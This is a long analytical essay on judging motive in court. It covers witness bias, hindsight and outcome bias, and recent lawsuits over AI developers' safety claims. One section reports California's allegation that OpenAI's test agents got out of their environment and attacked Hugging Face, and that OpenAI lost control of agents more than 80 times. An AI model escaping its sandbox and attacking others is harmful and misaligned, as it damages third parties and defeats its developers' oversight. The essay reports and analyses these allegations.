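Professional training doesn't remove the bias. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which 139 working auditors assessed ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. A real client would presumably have had more influence. In a later experiment, Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that students valuing a company stayed biased towards their own side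 in private, even when they could earn money for being impartial. They seem to have believed their own estimates, so a lawyer testing their honesty would not have detected the bias.

### How courts respond

English judges have gone furthest in applying this research. In Gestmin v. Credit Suisse (2013), a Portuguese investment company claimed, unsuccessfully, that the bank had given it bad advice about shares. Mr Justice Leggatt observed that people rewrite memories when they recall them, and that lawsuits make this worse. Witnesses often have a stake or a loyalty to one side, and they go over the documents with lawyers long after the events. He thought a judge in a commercial case should place "little if any reliance at all on witnesses' recollections" of conversations, and should rely instead on documents and known or probable facts. He still considered cross-examination useful, mainly for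 testing the documents and learning about the witness's working practices.

The Court of Appeal later stopped judges from treating this as a rule. In Kogan v. Martin (2019), a former couple disputed who had written the film *Florence Foster Jenkins*. The trial judge relied on Gestmin and found for the man. The appeal judges ordered a new trial, because knowing that memory is fallible doesn't excuse a judge from weighing all the evidence, including testimony. A different judge then found that the woman was a joint author with a 20% share. Informal conversations between executives, like a couple's work at home, often leave no record.

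The preference for documents is still strong on questions of motive. In Simetra v. Ikon (2019), Lord Justice Males valued internal emails and instant messages most, because in them "a witness's guard is down and their true thoughts are plain to see". A record made at the time avoids the distortions of later memory and usually the influence of the lawsuit, but it can still reflect self-deception. If the chief executive had already persuaded herself in February that the tests were useless, her emails from that month will be sincere but wrong.

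Courts also give weight to statements that hurt the person making them. US courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception when the speaker is unavailable and the remark was so damaging to her that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it. Suppose, for example, that there is a 95% chance an executive would say safety governed a launch if it did, and a 90% chance she would say so if it didn't. Her statement should raise a tester's confidence that safety governed the launch from 50% to only about 51%. If there is a 20% chance she would admit that money decided the launch if it did, and a 1% chance if it didn't, her admission should raise the tester's confidence that money decided it from 50% to about 95%.

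The Supreme Court sensibly limited the exception in Williamson v. United States (1994). Police had caught a man with cocaine in his car, and he said he was delivering it for someone else. The Court held that only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker qualify, because people mix true admissions with attempts to shift blame. An executive who admits that the company "moved too fast" may similarly be conceding something small to make a larger denial believable.

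Corroboration helps when the second source is independent. If a witness is three times as likely to give an account when it is true as when it is false, hearing it from one such witness raises a tester's confidence in it from 50% to 75%, and hearing it from a second, independent witness raises it to 90%. Two executives who own shares in the same company and prepared with the same lawyer may provide little more evidence than one.

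### How records fail

Like the rule against after-the-fact reasons, giving documents more weight than testimony favors companies that word their records carefully, because managers can put safety first in the minutes and discuss revenue by telephone. Drafts and informal messages are harder to write for show, so companies have an incentive to discard or withhold them.

Legal privilege is the main lawful way for a company to withhold internal communications. It protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and in Upjohn v. United States (1981) the Supreme Court extended it to employees at all levels who speak to their company's lawyers. The facts themselves aren't privileged, so an engineer must still answer questions about what a test found, but the company may keep secret what she told its lawyer about why managers ignored the result.

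Courts also have to judge mixed motives when they decide what is privileged, because companies often consult lawyers for legal and commercial reasons at once. In a 2014 case about the military contractor KBR, Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, held that an internal investigation was privileged if legal advice was one of its significant purposes. An appeals court in the West asks instead whether legal advice was the primary purpose. The Supreme Court took up a case on the question but dismissed it in 2023 without a decision. Under Kavanaugh's standard, an AI developer that has lawyers run its inquiry into a risky launch can probably keep the interviews from a court, even if it would have held the inquiry anyway.

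A cruder method is to delete records. Google set many internal chats to disappear after 24 hours and let employees decide which to keep, even after the game maker Epic had sued it. In 2023 a federal judge told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and Epic won. In the government's separate case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta (2024) imposed no penalty for the deleted chats, although he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail.

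Federal rules allow the most severe penalties for lost electronic messages only if a party intended to deprive its opponent of them. A court may therefore have to establish why a company deleted messages that would have shown its motives. Before a company has reason to expect a lawsuit, it usually has no general duty to keep such messages, so a developer can lawfully erase chats about a launch that nobody has yet questioned.

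Private notes survive more often, but a diary entry such as "we should just take the money", written after a bad meeting, may record a wish that the writer rejected the next morning. This is one difficulty with the private notes of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which became evidence in Musk v. Altman. An unguarded remark shows that a motive was present, which is enough for an any-motive standard. To show that the motive determined a decision, a tester would need evidence linking the two, such as an instruction sent the same week.

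### Witnesses to an AI developer's decisions

Almost everyone who knows why an AI developer released a model has a stake in the explanation. If the invented company is worth $20 billion and waiting would cost it $200 million, or 1% of its value, an executive with $40 million in shares would lose about $400,000 and a safety tester with $1 million in shares would lose about $10,000. The tester's smaller holding makes him a better witness, but he also has a career in the company and colleagues he may not want to harm. His professional standing may instead give him a reason to criticize the release, because safety work gets more respect and money when people think the danger is serious.

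People who leave can speak more freely, although not always. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, said he had expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth. His willingness to lose that much is strong evidence that he meant his criticism, but weaker evidence that he was right about his former managers' motives, which he had to infer.

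Other former employees have grievances, or gain an audience and funding by warning the public. Some become rivals. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and now market their company partly as more careful, so their account of why they left also helps their business. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. A court can't dismiss these witnesses, because they have firsthand knowledge, but it can give their opinions about motive less weight than the documents and dates they supply.

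| Witness | Likely bias | What would carry more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Executive with shares | Says safety governed the launch | An admission that revenue changed the date |
| Safety researcher with shares | Defends the company, or stresses the danger | An objection made in writing before the launch |
| Former employee | Blames former managers, or keeps quiet to protect shares | Specific events that others can confirm, or praise for a manager he otherwise criticises |
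| Rival | Says the company put profit first | An acknowledgement that the company gave up revenue for safety |

The researcher's written objection is useful even if he was biased when he wrote it, because it establishes that managers had heard the warning. They then have to explain what they did about it.

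## Hindsight

A written warning looks different once the harm it described has happened. Suppose a tester at the invented company writes in February that the model might help someone make a biological weapon, and the company launches on 1 March anyway. The managers knew the same things in February whether or not someone later misuses the model, but the memo looks like one of many worries they considered and set aside if nobody does, and like a warning they ignored for $200 million if somebody does.

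Two biases contribute to this. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it ended badly, even when the person judging knows how likely a bad outcome was.

### How strong the biases are

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Across all the events, telling people that an outcome had happened, whether or not it really had, raised the probability they gave it by an average of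 10.8 percentage points.

Which facts the students thought mattered also depended on who they believed had won. Those who thought the British had won rated it as important that British officers learned caution after early defeats, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated the same fact much lower. Someone reading a company's emails after an accident can make a similar mistake by picking out the few messages about cost and overlooking hundreds about other things.

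The average effect of hindsight bias is modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. This means a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more foreseeable than about 65% of people who don't know it do. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) had reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to an effect of nearly the same size, though it described the effect as small.

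Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a success with 890 participants in 2021 and failures in 2024 and 2025. Given the earlier studies, the bias is probably real, but it doesn't explain every harsh judgment after an accident.

The evidence for outcome bias has held up better. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students about a man with a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. His doctor went ahead, and the students rated that decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the students knew the risk of death was 8% in both versions.

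*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings differed between versions by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said the outcome should not count rated the decision lower when the patient died.

### How a trade-off comes to look like greed

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects findings of fault. They played 76 students evidence about a city with a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could keep an operator on duty through the winter to raise the bridge if ice and debris blocked the river. A flood would cause $1 million of damage. US courts often treat a precaution as necessary if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Under this rule, the city needed the operator only if the yearly chance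 of a flood was above 10%.

Some students heard the evidence as a planning committee, before any flood, and 24% of them would have hired the operator. Others heard it as jurors after a flood, and 57.7% found the city at fault for not hiring one. The groups had only about 25 people each. The jurors received no instruction on the burden of proof, which may have made the gap larger than it would be in a real trial.

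Suppose the true chance of a flood was 5% a year, which made the expected damage $50,000 a year. A city that declined to spend $100,000 could still have valued a dollar of other people's losses at up to $2 of its own money. After the flood, a juror may believe that the chance had been 20%, which puts the expected damage at $200,000. The same decision would then seem to show that the city valued a dollar of other people's losses at 50 cents or less, and the juror would conclude that the city was greedy because he had overestimated the risk.

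Outcome bias can lead a juror to the same conclusion even if he judges the risk correctly. He may accept the 5% figure and still feel that the decision was bad because a bakery flooded. He then looks for a reason for the bad decision, and the $100,000 is the obvious one. People also tend to judge an action as more intentional when it has bad results, and *Are Morally Bad Directors More Culpable?* applies this finding to company directors. Investigators of the Macondo blowout and the Boeing crashes read every remark about cost already knowing that people had died.

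However, an accident can be fair evidence of a bad decision. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) argues that commentators often fail to distinguish hindsight bias from the rational use of an outcome to infer what other people believed. An investigator who cannot see a company's files should become more suspicious after an accident. How suspicious the investigator should be depends on how common bad decisions are.

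Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave US magistrate judges a problem of this kind. A barrel fell from a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers secured 1 barrel in 1,000 carelessly, and 90% of those broke loose, compared with 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 barrels, 90 that were carelessly secured and 999 that were carefully secured would fall, so the chance that carelessness caused the injury was 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, but about as many put the chance above 75%.

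Once an investigator has the company's own test results and risk estimates, the accident adds little evidence about what the company knew. Markus Kneer makes a different objection, that ordinary people's idea of "reasonable" conduct depends on how things turn out, so by that standard, jurors who consider the outcome are not biased. Even if he is right, this idea of reasonableness doesn't help test motive, because managers have their motives before anyone knows the outcome.

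### Whether judges can ignore the outcome

Judges have more practice than students at setting information aside, but they don't always succeed. In another of their experiments, Guthrie and colleagues described a case in which a trial judge had dismissed a prisoner's lawsuit and penalised him. They told each judge in the study one of three results of the prisoner's appeal, then asked which result had been most likely. Of those who read that the appeals court had upheld the penalty, 81.5% chose that result, compared with 40.4% and 27.8% of the judges in the other two groups. Across the three groups, the shares choosing the result they had read added up to 172%, but would have added up to about 100% if the judges had ignored what they were told.

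The same researchers later found a case where hindsight affected judges much less. Some judges were asked to give a police officer a warrant to search a car, and 23.9% found sufficient grounds. Others learned that he had searched it without a warrant and found drugs and a murder weapon, and 27.7% thought the search was lawful, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers suggest that detailed rules on searches made the judges reason step by step rather than trust their impressions. If so, a tester would do better to ask whether a company met specific written criteria than whether it was careful enough.

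Telling people to ignore the outcome has little effect. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the average increase was still 9.2 points, not reliably different from the original 10.8. In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, the judge warned a third group of jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways the winter could have gone. In that group, 56% found the city at fault, almost the same as without the warning.

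Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, reports that paying people for accuracy doesn't remove hindsight bias. Researchers have reduced it by making people explain in detail how other outcomes could have happened. Rachlinski thought this too foreign to normal court procedure, but a panel reviewing an AI developer could easily do it.

### The law's protections and their costs

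Courts therefore rely on rules that limit the effect of hindsight, but each rule also excludes or excuses something that a person investigating motive would want to know about.

Courts judge negligence by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Under the "should have known" standard, a company can't escape blame by refusing to look for dangers. But hindsight can still affect the verdict, because jurors who know what happened must decide how obvious the danger was beforehand. California's claim that OpenAI should have foreseen its agents' attack on Hugging Face raises this difficulty.

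Courts can avoid part of the problem by using a standard that existed before the accident. They treat compliance with a safety regulation or an industry custom as evidence of care, and a doctor who followed accepted medical practice is usually safe from liability. But a whole industry may be careless. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a tugboat company lost barges in a storm after failing to give its tugs working radios, which would have warned the crews. The court held the company liable even though few tug owners supplied radios. Compliance is even weaker evidence of care when a developer writes its own safety framework, since it can set a standard that it already meets.

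A standard that protects people who follow it can also discourage good decisions. English courts once protected trustees who bought investments on an approved list and made trustees pay for losses on any others. At first the list contained only government bonds. Rachlinski notes that trustees therefore kept to safe, low-return investments, regardless of what would have suited the beneficiaries.

US courts also don't admit later repairs as proof of fault. Otherwise, if a company installed a guard rail the week after someone fell, jurors might too easily conclude that it should have been there before, and companies might delay repairs to avoid giving that impression. But under this rule, jurors may not learn how cheap the repair was. The rule doesn't cover a proposal for the same guard rail made before the accident. Such a proposal is better evidence of motive because it shows that someone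 considered the danger and the price.

The business judgment rule gives directors the strongest protection. When shareholders sue over a decision that lost money, a court presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders can rebut this, the court doesn't ask whether the decision was wise. Judges know less about business than directors do, and directors who had to pay for every failure would refuse risks that shareholders want them to take. In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery observed that a theoretical exception for outrageous decisions had never led to an award of money there. *Why Do Corporate Charters Waive Liability* (Spamann, 2015) points out that corporate charters also routinely release directors from paying for bad business decisions.

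The main drawback of this deference is that it also protects decisions that did put profit first. Suppose the invented company's directors read the test results, discuss them for an hour and approve the launch. They may have thought the risk was tiny, or they may have thought it was serious but wanted the $200 million. In either case, a court would often dismiss a shareholders' suit before anyone saw the directors' messages, so winning such a case does not show that the developer put safety first. People injured by the model can still sue the company for negligence, because the rule covers only shareholders' claims against directors.

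Organisations can also use hindsight as an excuse. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 amid allegations of a €3.2 billion accounting fraud. Bigus and Georgiou report in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* that when a European regulator criticised a German accounting watchdog for acting too slowly, the watchdog replied that the findings were "distorted by hindsight bias". But the Financial Times had questioned Wirecard's accounts in 2015, and in 2019 it published allegations that some of the company's clients did not exist. Warnings published before a collapse are good evidence against that excuse, although a fair critic would also ask how many honest companies had attracted similar reports.

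Reducing liability does not reliably solve the problem either. Bigus and Georgiou built a mathematical model of auditors who expect judges to be biased. In their model, a limit on damages makes auditors do either too much work or too little, and a more lenient standard of care gives the right result only if the leniency exactly offsets the bias.

### Decisions that nobody investigates

People make the opposite error when a risky decision ends well. If AI developers make 100 releases, each with a 2% chance of causing serious harm, two will cause harm on average. Investigators will review only those two, even though all 100 were equally risky and only luck determined which ones caused harm.

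Suppose also that in 30 of the 100, managers skipped a safety test to protect revenue, while in the other 70 they would have made the same decision with no money at stake. Investigators who examine only two releases have about a 49% chance of seeing none of the 30. On average, more than 29 of the 30 go unexamined and are assumed to be sound decisions. Hindsight bias makes investigators judge the two releases they examine more harshly, whatever the motives behind them, but it has no effect on the other 98, so it does not make up for the cases they miss.

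Managers can draw the wrong lesson from their own luck too. A developer that takes the 2% risk 20 times has about a 67% chance of causing no harm. A more careful developer, with a 0.1% risk each time, has a 98% chance. If a tester initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be the careful one or the reckless one, 20 harmless releases should raise her confidence that it is careful from 50% to only about 59%. Outcome bias may lead her to become much more confident than that, and the developer's managers may make the same mistake when they decide whether the next test is worth the delay.

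### Choosing decisions before anyone knows how they ended

Reviewers can avoid both errors by selecting decisions for review before their outcomes are known. If they draw 20 of the 100 releases at random, they should find about six of the 30 in which managers put revenue first. Their chance of missing all 30 is below 1 in 1,000, compared with about 49% for investigators who wait for two accidents. This assumes that reviewers can recognise such a decision from its file. A sample of 20 also gives only a rough estimate of how common these decisions are, since finding six would be consistent with a rate of about 15% to 50% of all releases.

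Reviewers who don't know the outcome don't need to be told to ignore it, and such instructions failed in the experiments. They also see decisions that accident investigators rarely see, in which the company gave up revenue for safety and nothing dramatic followed.

Early review would not make anyone better at predicting harm. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. If so, the students on the planning committee underestimated the risk of a flood, and reviewers may share a developer's optimism. That would seriously weaken a review of whether a model is safe. It would matter less in a review of motive, which depends on what the managers believed about the risk.

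For releases whose outcomes are known, a tester can show reviewers each file only up to the day of the decision. She can mix releases that led to harm with releases that didn't, and check whether the reviewers find more fault with the decisions behind the harmful ones. If they don't, the harm was probably bad luck rather than a sign of worse decisions. The method works only for releases that reviewers don't recognise, so it would be of little use for a famous accident.

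## AI developers' safety claims before courts and regulators

In spring 2026 a jury heard three weeks of evidence about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission for money, then decided the case on other grounds. In November, California sued the company over a cyberattack by its AI agents, and the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued five developers at once. In most of these cases the plaintiffs do not have to prove why a company acted, which makes the cases easier to win but means that a win would reveal less about motive.

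### What Musk claimed

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and sued it in August 2024. His main claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning property that its holder must use for a particular charitable purpose. He said he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI replied that he gave the money for its general purposes and that such gifts create no trust.

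In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. However, she called the founders' emails "highly suggestive".

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to end the case without a trial. It called Musk "a frustrated commercial competitor" and argued that he had no right to sue, because he had paid through intermediaries that owned the money once they received it. She refused on 15 January 2026, in a ruling FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She held that a donor who gives through an intermediary can still enforce a trust, and that whether Musk had attached his two conditions was a disputed fact for the trial. A judge at that stage must read the evidence in favour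 of the side that wants a trial, so her ruling doesn't show that Musk was right.

### Brockman's notes

The most direct evidence of motive was Greg Brockman's private notes from late 2017. The founders had realised they would need far more capital than donors could provide, and were arguing about how to raise it. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. In September he told the others to leave or commit to the nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance.

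Brockman was less committed in private. That September he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is much like a public benefit corporation). Days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders had given Musk "knowingly false assurances" for "personal self-enrichment". OpenAI's lawyers said there was no evidence that anyone had misled him in 2017. At the trial, Altman and Brockman said the quarrel was about power, and that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI and stopped funding it when they refused.

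The notes give some support to both accounts. In one entry Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want [Musk] out", which fits a struggle for control. In another he wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk. Someone might write that about a plan he is pursuing or one he has just rejected. Later events don't settle the question either. Three months after the November notes, OpenAI was still a nonprofit, but within about four months Altman was describing a new commercial venture to Microsoft. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, 16 months after the notes.

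Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, saw Altman's plans in March 2018 and wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. Scott had no obvious reason to embarrass a possible partner, so his email is good evidence that the plans might surprise donors, though it is not evidence of why OpenAI made them.

Brockman's notes would probably satisfy an any-motive standard, but the but-for standard would be harder for Musk to meet. OpenAI needed capital, and Musk's own Tesla proposal was a way to get it, so the founders might have set up a for-profit arm even if none had expected to get rich. A tester would look for choices that the need for capital doesn't explain, such as the size of the executives' stakes. Brockman testified that his is worth about $30 billion, which makes the line about $1 billion look worse now than it would have in 2017, when he couldn't have known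 what his stake would be worth.

### A verdict about time

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue for breach of charitable trust and for unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that one ought to give back). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they never got past the first question on the verdict form. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

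Musk had three years to sue over the trust, so he was too late if he knew or should have known of the breach before August 2021. OpenAI had sent him the terms of its planned for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement the following March. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He said OpenAI had changed gradually and that he didn't understand how far it had gone until Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023. Some evidence supported him. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", although the cap on their profits was above $250 billion, and the judge saw no evidence that Altman had given him the details of the cap.

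The lawyers disagreed about what the verdict meant. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo called the time limit "technical" and pointed out that nobody had ruled on the trust. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the decision "a substantive one". Molo is right that the jury made no finding about the mission. But Savitt also has a point, because jurors who thought Musk should have known about the change by 2021 presumably didn't think OpenAI had hidden it well.

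Time limits on lawsuits suit a single broken promise better than a gradual change. If a donor sues over the first small step away from a mission, a court may find that nothing much has happened yet. If the donor waits until the change is obvious, the defendants can argue that the donor should have sued at the first step.

Musk called the verdict "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). His prospects look poor because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, said appeals over such time limits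 are very rare because the rule is usually clear (Syracuse University College of Law, *He Took Too Long*).

### What a ruling on the mission would have required

The court could have ruled for Musk on his trust claim only if it found that his gifts created a trust, that its terms included the conditions he described, and that OpenAI's leaders broke them. It could have ruled for him on unjust enrichment only if it found that the leaders gained something at his expense and had no right to keep it.

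None of these findings depends on motive. A trustee who breaks the terms of a trust for a good reason has still broken them. If Musk had won, OpenAI could still have said, without contradicting the verdict, that it restructured because the mission needed capital. OpenAI would have won if the jury had found no trust, even if its founders had thought only of money.

The fraud claim, which Gonzalez Rogers also allowed to proceed in January, came closer. Under California law, a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it doesn't mean to keep it, and Brockman's notes bear directly on that. But this tests only intent, and a founder could have lied about staying a nonprofit to get rich, to get rid of Musk, or because he sincerely thought the mission would fail without investors. The claims that the jury rejected in May did not include fraud.

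### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it on 16 November, about a year after he agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring. No court has ruled on the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

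The state alleges that OpenAI's public assurances did not match its practice. According to the complaint, OpenAI told customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state says the company broke its own internal policies and "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had got out of the test environment. It also says the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company days later. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

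Bonta's complaint also alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". In his newsletter, he wrote that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The allegation about assurances is easier to test, because a court can compare what OpenAI told the public with its policies and monitoring records. The allegation about growth is an inference from the same lapses, and it is uncertain because the state hasn't yet said which part of "ignored or missed" applies. A manager who ignored a warning to stay on schedule had a commercial motive, but one who never noticed it may have had no motive.

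OpenAI's admission of 80 incidents is credible because it hurts the company, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each incident was. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from models during training and experiments. A developer has to test a model without protections to learn the worst it could do, so the allegation is less damning than it sounds, but the practice makes the security of the test environment more important. The best evidence for Bonta's claim about growth would be a proposal for closer monitoring that a manager rejected because it would slow research.

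The state says it can't get that kind of evidence. Bonta served a subpoena around the end of September (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)) and sued about seven weeks later, accusing OpenAI of stonewalling. According to the state, the company has produced only public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, the state has only what OpenAI wrote for other people to read, and none of the internal messages in which employees might explain their reasons.

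A company may refuse to hand over documents because they are damaging, but it may also be protecting legal advice or security details, or think the demand is too broad. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the documents.

In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, Barmann (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also said that OpenAI takes the problem seriously and has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Other developers may have the same problem, but that does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards. If every developer struggles to control its agents, a developer's claim that its controls are robust needs more justification.

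Other states are also relying on deception law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). In August, Alabama demanded documents under its deceptive trade practices law (Alabama Attorney General, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026).

### Public Citizen and the Federal Trade Commission

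Public Citizen and its allies sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies on 12 November, four days before California acted. They are asking for an injunction, a court order to stop or change the companies' conduct. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which sets out their case, quotes the developers' own warnings and argues that those warnings are true, whereas Bonta alleges in California's case that OpenAI misled people about safety.

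The complaint quotes Altman as saying that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. It also cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It alleges that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems and are building more powerful ones anyway.

The quotations are decent evidence of what the companies knew, but they are weaker as confessions because a warning can also help the company that gives it. The complaint quotes a statement in Anthropic's registration documents that the insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later claim they weren't warned. Warnings about powerful AI can also make a company's product sound impressive.

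Unlike the attorney general, the plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the conduct they are challenging, a requirement that has applied to private parties since 2004. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations to meet in 2023, when it held that a doctors' association could sue because it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Public Citizen may be able to make a similar argument, but it will have to connect its spending to the developers' conduct.

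The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. A demand is a step in an inquiry and does not mean that the commission has found wrongdoing. The commission usually requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim. This standard would suit safety claims well, because investigators can ask what evidence the company had at the time. In 2024 the commission accused Evolv, a maker of AI weapon scanners, of exaggerating how well its scanners found weapons in schools. It did not need to establish whether Evolv's managers were greedy or just too optimistic. Evolv settled and let some schools cancel their contracts.

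### Why these cases avoid motive

The table compares what each kind of claim requires.

| Claim | What the accuser has to show | Whether state of mind matters |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | The gift created a trust, and someone broke its terms | No |
| Fraud by false promise | The speaker never meant to keep the promise | Yes, but intent rather than motive |
| Deceptive practice, California | The statement was likely to deceive the public | Only for the size of the penalty |
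| Unfair practice, California | Under one common test, the harm outweighs the justification | Some courts weigh the company's motives |
| Public nuisance, California | The company helped create a hazard to the public | Knowledge of the hazard can matter |
| Deception, FTC | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them | No |

Suppose the invented company's website says that it completes its biological weapons tests before every launch, but it launches on 1 March with the tests unfinished. A prosecutor can use a test log and the launch date to prove that the statement was false. It was false whether the managers wanted the $200 million or thought the tests were pointless. To prove that they launched for the money, the prosecutor would need their messages, their testimony and a good answer to the same-decision defence.

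Deception law can also cover statements that don't look like advertisements. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of using sweatshops, and it defended itself in press releases and letters. A Californian sued over those statements, and in Kasky v. Nike (2002) the California Supreme Court held that they were commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political argument. Nike later settled for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether its statements were false. A blog post about how a developer tests its models could fall under the same rule, although the developer would argue that it was joining a public debate about AI.

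Penalties can be large even without proof of motive. California can claim up to $2,500 for each violation, and a court may count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. Judges consider whether the misconduct was wilful when they set the amount, so evidence that managers knew a statement was false, or made it to protect revenue, can increase the penalty.

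Deception law mainly protects people who rely on a statement, but the attack harmed Hugging Face regardless of what it had read about OpenAI's testing. California therefore also alleges a public nuisance, an old legal category for hazards that affect a whole community. In 2017 a California appeals court held three paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies eventually paid $305 million. Liability depended on what they knew and did, so the court didn't have to decide how much of their motive was profit. OpenAI could reply that a test that has ended is not a continuing hazard, which may be why California stresses in its complaint that similar attacks came to light after July.

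Unfairness claims are the exception because, under one version of the test, a judge weighs the harm to the victim against "the reasons, justifications and motives of the alleged wrongdoer". An appeals court set out this version in Motors, Inc. v. Times Mirror (1980), but California courts disagree about which version to use. If a judge applied this one to Public Citizen's suit, the developers' reasons for continuing would become part of the case, and the plaintiffs could ask for documents about them.

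A win for California would establish less than the accusation suggests, because the case avoids the question of motive. Proof that OpenAI overstated its monitoring would show that it made misleading statements about safety, but not whether it did so because it put growth first or because the people who wrote the statements didn't know what was happening in the laboratory.

### California's SB 53 and the European rules

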